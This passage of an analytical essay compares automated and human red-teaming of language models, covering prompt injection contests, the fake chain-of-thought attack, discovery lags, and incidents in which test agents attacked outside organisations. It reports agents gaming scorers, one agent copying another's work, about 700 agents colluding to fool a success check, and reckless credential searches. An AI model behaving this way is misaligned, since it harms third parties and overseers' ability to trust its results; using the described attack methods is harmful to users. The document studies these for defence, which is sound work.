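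GPT-Red has also attacked a system in use, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it achieved all three of its assigned goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is better evidence of practical skill than a contest score, although the test covered only one system and GPT-Red had rehearsed for it.

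### What the 13% probably measures

OpenAI describes the 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios in its announcement, but as average attack success rates in its paper. The difference matters a great deal for the human figure.

The 13% is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because Dziemian and colleagues report that even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 35% of them. GPT-5.1 failed in at least as large a share, even though it joined the contest late. The 13% also cannot be the success rate across all human attempts, because that rate was at most 8.5% for any model and much lower for OpenAI's models.

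A third possibility fits better, which is that the 13% figure for GPT-5.1 is an average over recorded attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and reran each one on every model, including models the attacker had not targeted. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. OpenAI's models were among the more resistant, so the average for GPT-5.1 could easily be 13%.

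If that is the explanation, GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.1, while the human attacks were already finished and many had been written for other models. The people in the original contest could also see how the target responded before submitting an attack. They would presumably have done better than 13% if OpenAI had invited them back to attack GPT-5.1 with the same number of attempts. GPT-Red might still have won, but probably by a smaller margin.

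Tests that use recorded attacks can greatly underestimate human attackers. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written prompts with four published sets that they class as human red-teaming. The harder of their two machine-written sets succeeded on GPT-4o 82% of the time, while none of the human sets exceeded 3.2%. Yet Kritz and colleagues report a human success rate of 98% on GPT-4o. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is probably mainly because old, fixed prompts can't be adapted to the target's responses. Developers may also have trained their models on published sets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resisted all of the recorded human attacks from the contest, but this is weak evidence of how it would fare against the people who wrote them.

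### Attempts and access

Which attacker does better can depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 95% after 300. A crowd can therefore break nearly every scenario even though almost all of its attempts fail.

Wang, Yin and colleagues built PIMiner, an automated attacker that keeps a written library of strategies that worked on earlier targets and consults it when attacking a new one. They tested it on 21 of the contest scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on the first attempt in 28.6% of scenarios, which they contrast with the 1.0% of human attempts that succeeded against the same model. But PIMiner had already practised on Sonnet 4.5 with 20 other scenarios from the contest, and the human average includes beginners and casual experiments.

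Human red-teamers look stronger than PIMiner against Claude Opus 4.5. They broke 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), while PIMiner broke one of 21 (4.8%). However, the people made about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario, while PIMiner made ten per scenario. Neither result shows which is the better attacker.

| Comparison | Target | People | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kritz and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o | 98% of harmful requests | 91% and 93% of harmful requests |
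| Diao and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-4o | At most 3.2% of recorded prompts | 82% of prompts in the harder set |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Several models with defences | 100% of scenarios as a group, 75% for the best person | 69% of scenarios |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 13%, probably of recorded attacks | 84% of scenarios |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% of attempts | 28.6% of scenarios on the first attempt |

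The human success rate per attempt depends on who is attacking. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people attacked six models with and without a filter called PromptGuard, and they succeeded more often with the filter on five of the six. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% of submissions without the filter to 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the participants had probably changed or learned something in between.

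Attackers also differ in how much information they have about the target. During training, GPT-Red sometimes had access to the defender's complete record of actions and the probabilities it had assigned to each token. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot generally sees only its replies. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports an experiment in which the target diagnosed why an attack had failed and a separate model wrote the next one. Removing the target's reasoning from the diagnosis lowered attack success by 6% to 17%, so extra access helps but isn't decisive. PIMiner received only the agent's final output and whether each attack had worked, yet it broke GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of scenarios without having practised on it.

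PIMiner's result is useful support for OpenAI's because university researchers obtained it on the same contest with a much cheaper method. Automated attackers seem to be good at these scenarios. A company testing its own model can also give its attacker far more access than an outsider has, which would be unfair in a contest but helps the company find flaws before anyone else does.

### Scenarios that somebody else chose

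In both main experiments, the organisers chose the harmful action, where the attack would go, and what counted as success, so attackers only had to find text that worked. Gray Swan's participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action the agent had to take. Even in the vending machine test, people set the three goals.

To find a flaw in a product, somebody first has to suspect that a particular channel or action could be dangerous. An automated attacker's high score in fixed scenarios suggests that it would shorten the search after that point, but the score is little evidence of how long the suspicion takes to arise.

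### Nine months of progress

The automated search that Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its attacks. By July 2026, OpenAI could start from GPT-5.5 and add a very large training run. Nasr and colleagues had limited their judgement to "at this moment in time", so a better attacker nine months later doesn't contradict them. Their finding was probably right for the search they tested, but it is a weak guide to the attackers of late 2026.

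Human red-teamers have also been learning. Gray Swan held its contest again in early 2026, April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. A three-week public bug bounty followed, with large prizes for prompt injections against the versions of agents that customers use. These events could compare people and automated attackers more fairly if both worked on the same targets in the same weeks, with equal access and numbers of attempts.

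Many newer experiments compare automated attackers only with each other. In November, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested its attacker against three recent ones, including PIMiner. In research on software, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of AI agents for security work, found that only about 12% of studies compared the agents with people. Comparisons between machines can show steady progress, but they can't show whether people would have found the same flaws just as soon.

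### How much time automation saves

Automation has a clearer advantage in working time. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode used the company's own tool to attack Meta's Llama Scout model. The operator described the goals in ordinary language and wrote no code. The tool chose the methods and ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials in total, in about three hours. The attacks had 68 goals, such as getting the model to produce harmful instructions or biased text.

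The reported success rate of 85% is too high. It counts 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial. The other 152 findings, all of low severity, appear to be cases that the study classes as refusals. The same language model wrote and judged the attacks, which is questionable because Kritz and colleagues' attackers often overrated their own work. Still, 401 jailbreaks in three hours is far more than a person could write by hand.

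The study had no human group, so the "weeks" in the paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", are an estimate of how long manual work takes. Dheekonda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the tool's choice of strategies with an expert's. They expect a full assessment to take days, because the three-hour run used only a small part of the tool's catalogue.

Less human labour doesn't always mean a lower total cost. GPT-Red needed a training run on the scale of a commercial model's. PIMiner's training, by contrast, required about $20 of queries to its targets, plus a subscription to the model that wrote the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt by their attacker takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for the three rivals once training is included. A developer could afford to repeat such inexpensive searches for every new version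 of a model.

Automated testing would shorten the lag between a model's release and the discovery of its flaws, but only for known types of attack. If a manual test begins on the day of release and takes three weeks to find a familiar kind of jailbreak, an automated test that takes three hours cuts the lag from three weeks to less than a day. Running the automated test before release prevents the lag. Automated testing would not speed up the discovery of types of attack missing from the tool's catalogue.

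The time saved also depends on someone running the test. Meta released Llama Scout in 2025, and Dreadnode published its results in May 2026. If any of those jailbreaks were previously unknown, attackers could have used them for months before a three-hour search found them.

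## Experiments on whether AI finds new kinds of attack

An automated test can quickly catch kinds of attack that people already know. New kinds take time to discover, and a tool can shorten that time only if it can find them without a person first supplying the idea.

To judge whether a tool can find new kinds of attack, it is more useful to ask who supplied the idea than how often the attack succeeds, because a tool can score well with a method that people invented. In some published experiments, people devised the whole method. In others, an agent started from human methods and rewrote them, and in one case an attacker learned its strategy through training.

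### A method that people devised

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence in which separate models screen conversations and block harmful ones. Human red-teamers had spent more than 3,700 hours on that defence and found only one fully successful attack. An automated run against it cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, and a run against the filter that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

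The $330 figure excludes most of the work. People spent months on research and development before the first successful run, and a researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with UK AISI's help. If three people worked on the research and development for four months, they put in about 1,900 hours, roughly half of what the earlier red-teamers spent. The test accounts were also exempt from bans. An ordinary user with so many blocked requests would probably have been banned long before the run finished.

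The machine therefore did the trial and error on an idea that people supplied. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections against this method. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

### Agents that rewrote attack programs

Three research groups let AI agents rewrite the programs that generate attacks. All three adapted autoresearch, a loop published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, in which an agent edits a program, runs it, studies the results and edits it again. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) used the loop to attack models with downloadable weights. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used it to attack chatbots, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026)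 used it to attack coding agents.

| Experiment | Access to the target | What the agent started with | Attack success rate | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Full, including internal workings | 33 published methods and their results | Up to 80% of 40 harmful questions | 47.5% |
| *AutoRISE* | Replies only | Nine known techniques and a list of suggestions | 40.0% of 200 prompts, averaged over five unfamiliar models | 23.0% |
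| *Agent Hacks Agents* | Actions and replies, but not the model's internals | An empty library, plus public example attacks for tests of indirect injection | 47.0% of new test cases, with one attempt at each | 32.8% |

The Claudini result is the best supported of the three. Every method had the same computing budget, and two separate runs beat the older methods, scoring 75% and 80%. The agent had developed its programs on one harmful question, which wasn't among the 40. In another experiment, programs that the agents developed on unrelated models succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best older program reached 82% after tuning. However, Nasr and colleagues had already reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign in a different test, using a language model that rewrote attacks directly.

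AutoRISE's 17-point lead depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, on which 88% of its prompts worked. That model counted as unfamiliar, but the agent had practised on the larger GPT-4.1. Without GPT-4.1-mini, AutoRISE's average falls to 28.0% and the best competing prompt set's to 19.5%, which cuts the lead to 8.5 points. The competing prompt sets were also fixed, and nobody had adapted them to the targets.

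In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the competing method that scored 32.8% was the attack program AutoRISE had produced. But the benchmarks' own published attacks averaged about 37% in the same settings, so the new system's lead over existing attacks was about ten points. Its agents also ran on stronger models than most of the competing methods used. Mao and colleagues ran a check on one target, without AutoRISE, in which the new system used the same model as those methods. It tied on one benchmark and led by 1 and 11 points on the others.

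The starting library made a large difference to Claudini's results. Panfilov and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, replacing the 33 methods with a single published method and an internet connection. The agents tried to reduce an error score. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 0.12 with the library but only to 2.12 without it. It reached 2.12 partly by finding another published method online. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

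Panfilov and colleagues traced the source of each improvement and found that most of the progress came from combining parts of older methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to keep a search from getting stuck. They write that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty", but they treat this result as a lower limit on what agents can do. Their agents had to run a complete attack before learning anything, whereas a human researcher would look at partial results and follow up on hunches.

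Some of the agents' more inventive strategies were ways of cheating. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent stopped improving its program and began to exploit the scoring, for instance by exceeding the permitted length. Its score improved greatly on the practice question but not on new ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that the test allowed a shortcut. The researchers excluded that version because it satisfied the test without being a better attack program. An unfamiliar strategy with a high score may therefore exploit a flaw in the test rather than in the target.

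### What happened when the known techniques failed

Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE against two groups of models. Against four moderately resistant models, three of the agent's nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successful attacks, so it had little need for new ones. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques worked in only 1% to 2% of attempts. The agent then developed two techniques that Gautam and colleagues call "structural inventions". One uses a cipher and the other surrounds the request with many examples, and together they produced 97% of that run's successes. The two runs together cost $116.

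This suggests that an agent tries new kinds of attack mainly when the old ones stop working. A company that tests only weak models may wrongly conclude that its attacker can't find new kinds of attack, when it didn't try any because the old ones still worked.

Gautam and colleagues also measured how much it helped to let the agent rewrite the program. They ran three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. In the later rounds, an agent that could change only numerical settings succeeded in 46% of attempts on average. An agent that could also add techniques described in words succeeded in 64%, and one that could rewrite everything succeeded in 79%. But the best rounds of the last two were almost equal, at 83% and 85%. Each version was run only once, on one target, and the results are better evidence that rewriting makes success rates steadier than that it makes otherwise impossible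 attacks possible.

Mao and colleagues had their system save explanations rather than attacks. Each explanation covers why an attack worked, which condition made it possible, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. One agent had to commit to an explanation before another agent wrote the attack, and the system kept the explanation only after at least three confirmations. When the researchers removed the requirement to name disproving evidence, success on new cases fell by an average of 13 points.

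The system finished with 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. The largest is false claims of authorisation, and others include fictional framing and harm split into innocent-looking steps. None of these three would surprise an experienced red-teamer, and AutoRISE's starting techniques already included roleplay and gradual escalation. The system seems to have found useful generalisations within known classes of attack.

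Such generalisations can still reduce the time it takes to find later instances. When explanations found on one model were used on another, they kept 88% of the success rate of explanations found on the target itself, so a tester doesn't have to start again after every model update. The explanations also help with repairs. When Mao and colleagues added checks aimed at the conditions behind each family, attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 points.

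### The fake chain-of-thought attack

Fake chain-of-thought attacks are the best candidate for a new class of attack discovered by AI. OpenAI credits the discovery to an early version of GPT-Red, an attacker it trained against defending models. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In these attacks, outside text imitates that reasoning, and the model acts on the conclusions as if they were its own.

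OpenAI reports that GPT-Red first used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, and that more complex attacks, such as the fake chain of thought, appeared only later in training, as the defenders improved. AutoRISE similarly turned to new techniques after its old ones failed. The fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

People found the same attack independently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks, and with about 60% on average under the new attack. The rate under the new attack ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family and exceeded 80% for the other three models. People came up with the idea for the attack, and a language model wrote the text of each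 one.

### How to tell a new class from a recombination

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues divided the attacks that experts had used on image classifiers into reusable parts and had a program search through combinations of those parts. Against 24 defences, the program found significantly stronger attacks than the leading automatic tool in 10 cases and did at least about as well in the others. But it could only combine parts that people had supplied, so if an attack needed a new part, an expert had to add that part before the program could find the attack. Yao and colleagues wrote that the discovery of truly new attacks could not be fully automated at the time.

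An agent that can write any program isn't limited to a fixed set of attacks, so AutoRISE could in principle have produced one unlike anything in its starting list. But Claudini's results without the library suggest that the attacks an agent tries depend heavily on what it has been shown. Even without a library, the agent starts with some knowledge of earlier work, because its underlying model was trained on much of the published research.

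AutoRISE's two "inventions" resemble earlier ideas, which weakens the claim that they are new. The nine starting techniques already included "encoding tricks", which are closely related to the cipher, and "few-shot poisoning", which is closely related to the use of many examples. Researchers had also published an attack called "many-shot jailbreaking" in April 2024, so at least one of the two classes was already known. The agent still deserves credit for working out which ideas to develop and which model to use each one on.

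Automatic measures of novelty are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Novelty made up 10% of the score that AutoRISE's agent tried to raise, but AutoRISE measured it only by comparing the meaning of each prompt with that of prompts from the previous three rounds. An old technique in a new setting could count as novel, and so could a technique that the agent had abandoned four rounds earlier.

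Attacks can also be classified by why they work. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, even though hidden labels mark whether it came from the user, a web page or the model itself. They measured this confusion about the speaker inside the models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data with ordinary prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Confusion also predicted the success of attacks that use fake chain-of-thought. If attacks are classified by cause, the fake chain-of-thought attack is therefore a variant of prompt injection, which people have discussed since 2022.

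The answer changes if attacks are classified by which defences stop them. In a test where an agent read a web page containing malicious instructions, five of the six models resisted at least 98% of ordinary prompt injections, but attacks using fake reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time across all six. A developer who had defended against the known attacks would still have been vulnerable to this one.

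Sorting attacks by defence is arguably more useful for measuring lags, because it identifies flaws that would have stayed open without the discovery. Used alone, though, it counts too many attacks as new. If a filter blocks one exact sentence, any paraphrase gets past it, but nobody would call each paraphrase a new class of attack. A stricter version would also require that a single fix stop many different instances of the new attack.

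### How far the fix reaches

The fake chain-of-thought attack comes close to meeting that requirement. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated, and fake chain-of-thought attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's paper reports that the resistance rate rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

A low success rate on known examples doesn't show that the underlying confusion has gone. Ye and colleagues agree that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack, but they think the models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The models would then still be relying on style, when the secure method is to check where the text came from. Ye and colleagues also think that a model learning to doubt its own reasoning is a safety problem in itself.

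OpenAI's published examples offer some evidence to the contrary. In several of them, GPT-5.6 dismisses the planted text as an injection in a search result or file, which is closer to recognising its source. But OpenAI shows only a few cases, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced its decision.

Tests on unfamiliar attacks are more informative. OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in one. Its training therefore helped it resist unfamiliar attacks, but some still succeeded.

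### How soon people would have found it

GPT-Red probably did little to shorten the lag for this class of attack, because people found it at about the same time. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI launched a public red-teaming contest for its open model gpt-oss-20b, with a prize fund of $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ye and colleagues say they developed the attack for this contest in late 2025 and won. In the blog post *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner, another successful entrant, picks Ye and Cui's project as a favourite from more than 600 submissions.

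The date of GPT-Red's discovery is less clear. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, the company had been training earlier versions of GPT-Red for six months, which points to a discovery in 2026. OpenAI's paper says that attacks from those versions were used in training as early as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which would allow a slightly earlier date. The paper calls the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and describes Ye and colleagues' work as concurrent. GPT-Red was probably no more than a few months ahead of people and may well have been behind them.

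Other people also found similar attacks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes a 2025 attack by Kuo and colleagues that fed models altered versions of their own reasoning. The attack cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also used imitation reasoning against gpt-oss-20b.

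The lag for the class was therefore short even without GPT-Red. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The contest entry came within about 15 months, so the lag was no longer than that even if Kuo and colleagues' attack belongs to a different class. If the class includes any text that impersonates a more trusted speaker, the lag starts in 2022, because chatbots have relied on labels for different speakers since then. But people knew about that broader class long before GPT-Red.

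People may not find every new class of attack this quickly. Reasoning models were new and prominent, and OpenAI was offering half a million dollars for flaws in one of them. People might take much longer to find a weakness in an obscure feature, so a machine that found it first would save far more time. Independent discoveries also attract notice because two groups publish the same thing. If GPT-Red had found a class that nobody else was close to finding, there would be no matching paper, and OpenAI might have had good reason to keep the details private.

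Two searchers can also reach the same idea because they started in the same place. In the Claudini experiments, the two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same improvement. Both had studied the same 33 methods, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the idea was the easiest good one to reach from there. Researchers also need to check that the agents are working independently. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same computers, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

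A more direct test would use a capable model whose training data ended before people had described a particular class of attack, which for many-shot jailbreaking means before April 2024. Researchers would give the model the AI products of that time and record how long it took to find the class, if it ever did. Repeating this for a dozen classes would also show which ones it missed. But models from early 2024 are far weaker than today's attackers, so somebody would have to train a modern model on old data, which would be expensive.

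## What deployed AI systems show about discovery lags

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best guide to AI discovery lags is the record of when people found flaws in deployed systems. That record is sparse, and there appears to be no public register of flaws in AI models comparable to the CVE list for software.

Some flaws in AI products get CVE records, such as EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The format suits a flaw that one company can patch in one product better than it suits a jailbreak, since the same trick may work with slightly different wording on models from several companies.

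The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near-misses involving AI, gives dates for events rather than flaws. Entry 1633, on AI agents that attacked outside parties during a British government test, gives the incident date as 26 July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the attacks ran from 25 to 28 July, and staff noticed them on the 28th. The database's date is therefore neither the start nor the end of a discovery lag.

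### Dates for five classes of attack

A whole class of attack is easier to date, because somebody usually publishes a paper or blog post about it. The table lists four classes with early reports that OpenAI cites in its paper on GPT-Red, plus the fake chain-of-thought attack. Each class has at least two plausible starting points, depending on which product or feature made the attack possible.

| Class of attack | Early public report | Later starting point | Lag | Earlier starting point | Lag |
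|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | OpenAI makes instruction-following models its default, January 2022 | 8 months | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to developers, June 2020 | 27 months |
| Prompt injection through web pages | February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Under 1 month | GPT-3, June 2020 | 32 months |
| Suffixes found by an algorithm | July 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months | Instruction-following models, January 2022 | 18 months |
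| Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | Claude accepts 100,000 tokens, May 2023 | 11 months | GPT-3, June 2020 | 46 months |
| Fake chain of thought | Late 2025 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | About 15 months | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 3 years |

The lag for many-shot jailbreaking is better measured from the later date. The attack fills a prompt with a great many examples of a model answering harmful questions, and GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a 46-month lag counted from GPT-3 is misleading. The earlier date is more reasonable for prompt injection, because developers could paste outside text into GPT-3's prompts from the start, although the model followed instructions less reliably than its successors.

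With the later starting points, discovery seems to slow down, with lags growing from 8 months to 15, but this trend depends on how one attack is classified. If the 2025 attack by Kuo and colleagues, which fed models altered versions of their own reasoning, counts as a fake chain of thought, the last lag falls to about five months. With the earlier starting points, lags grow partly because three of the five start in June 2020, so among those three, the class discovered last must have the longest lag.

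Five cases with such uncertain dates can't establish a trend, and the table leaves out any class not yet found. The dates also don't show what automation contributes, since people came up with all five ideas and GPT-Red arrived at the last one at about the same time as they did.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to jailbreak two leading AI systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer searched for a universal jailbreak that would make each system help with biological misuse. The search took minutes on the first system and several hours on the second, or about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

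Some of the 40-fold difference may reflect different developers rather than six months of progress. UK AISI does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies, and it found that safeguards vary hugely between companies. Safeguards also vary hugely between types of request, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

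A search can take longer even as searchers improve. If defences become 200 times harder to break and attackers become five times faster, the search takes 40 times as long. The measurement also stops at the first success, so it depends on the easiest jailbreak the expert can find. A developer who blocks the easiest one makes the next search longer, even if thousands of harder ones remain.

A discovery lag also depends on how soon somebody starts looking. If nobody starts a ten-minute search for a year, the lag is a year. Lags could therefore have shortened despite the 40-fold increase, if more people now test new models promptly.

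Human red-teamers spent 3,700 hours on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that flaws in the best-defended systems take far more work to find than flaws in the two systems compared here. But that figure is a group's total, so it can't be directly compared with the figures for those two systems.

### Attack success across GPT releases

OpenAI has a longer series of measurements for its own models. Starting with GPT-5.2, it included attacks from early versions of GPT-Red in training. It later used the finished GPT-Red to attack successive models in its copy of the Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red's success rate was 84% against GPT-5.1. The rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have lower success rates, because the test left out the protections that surround the model in a finished product.

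The timing suggests that automated attacks made the models more resistant, but each release differed from the last in many other ways. A smaller controlled experiment is better evidence. OpenAI trained copies of a defending model against three kinds of attacker: one that learned alongside the defender, one that didn't learn but could revise its attacks after trying them on the defender, and one that did neither. When tested on unfamiliar direct prompt injections, the copy trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

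Other developers' models have also improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, so models can evidently resist such attacks without being trained against GPT-Red.

A success rate below 4% could mean that each attempt has a small, independent chance of working in every scenario, or that the attack always works in a few scenarios and never in the rest. In the first case, with a 4% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 98% of scenarios. In the second case, extra attempts would achieve nothing, and developers could identify the vulnerable scenarios and fix them.

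Either way, OpenAI has not removed the class. Some of the attacks it kept out of GPT-5.6's training still worked, as did a few fake chain-of-thought attacks. GPT-Red, the attacker in the contest test, had supplied much of the training material, so GPT-5.6 may have become especially good at resisting it. OpenAI adds that GPT-Red had less training in jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several messages. Its low success rate in the contest is little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists those.

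A stronger attacker may also find flaws after a weaker one stops finding them. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red try to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks, with three runs each. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then made little further progress, while GPT-Red broke harder ones. If OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.5, it might have wrongly concluded that few flaws were left. GPT-Red's successor could likewise find flaws in GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red missed.

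### Models that disappear before anyone finds the flaw

OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, a new model about every two months. If developers keep replacing models this quickly, discovery lags will look short no matter how slow the search for flaws is.

Suppose searchers find a given flaw at a rate of 0.1 a month, so the expected lag is ten months, but the developer retires each model after two. Searchers find only 18% of the flaws before the model is retired. Those flaws are just under one month old on average when found, because each model is in use for only two months. An analyst who looked only at the flaws that were found would conclude that discovery takes about a month. The other 82% either disappear with the old model or carry over, undetected, into the new one.

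Many flaws seem to carry over from one model to another. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models that GPT-Red had not trained against, many still worked, and they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models. Measuring the lag from the latest release would leave out the time that users of the older models had been exposed.

Developers could keep their old models and run each new attack on them to find the first vulnerable one. This would give the discovery lag a tested starting date instead of a debatable one.

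### Failures that came to light by happening

People found the flaws described so far by looking for them. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed failures of a different sort, in which AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked outside people or organisations without being asked to. Anthropic's and UK AISI's tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so the agents were not in ordinary use, but their targets were real.

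| Who ran the test | First known attack | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 25 July 2026 | Noticed on 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI | 8 July 2026 | Disclosed by 21 July | At most 13 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 | Disclosed on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Found in August | About 7 months |

These delays are measured from the attack to its discovery, so they are shorter than the discovery lag of the underlying flaw. They depended mostly on who was monitoring the systems. UK AISI's security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. They were using general network monitoring, and UK AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the test could have alerted them sooner.

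Anthropic found its incidents in stored records. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across the fourth while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

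Automated search shortened one kind of delay here, since people could hardly have read 141,000 transcripts, let alone 481 million. But it was a search for attacks that had already happened.

### Whether earlier tests had given a warning

The OpenAI incident was the largest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been trying to complete tasks that a setup mistake had made impossible. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer (the success check) worked, so that they could fool it.

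Activity leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not investigate incidents from before July, so their findings cannot show whether any test had flagged the behaviour or whether staff had understood it. METR has since asked for the means to check how often similar incidents occurred during training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Such a check would date the start of the failure much more accurately. In any case, testing one agent alone could not have revealed what 1,200 agents would do together.

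Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, but milder forms had appeared before. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, took reckless steps such as searching for users' credentials. The published assessment of Mythos 5 also mentions occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

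As with prompt injection, whether the tests had found this flaw depends on how narrowly one defines it. If the flaw is recklessness in pursuit of a task, Anthropic knew about it months earlier, and the company says the incidents were not a new kind of failure. But nobody reading about a search for credentials would have expected a model to publish malicious software that 15 outside systems then installed. The tests had revealed the tendency but not its severity, which a developer needs to know when deciding on a release.

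Anthropic also took about six weeks longer to identify the flaw in Claude than to find the attacks. On 30 July, it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

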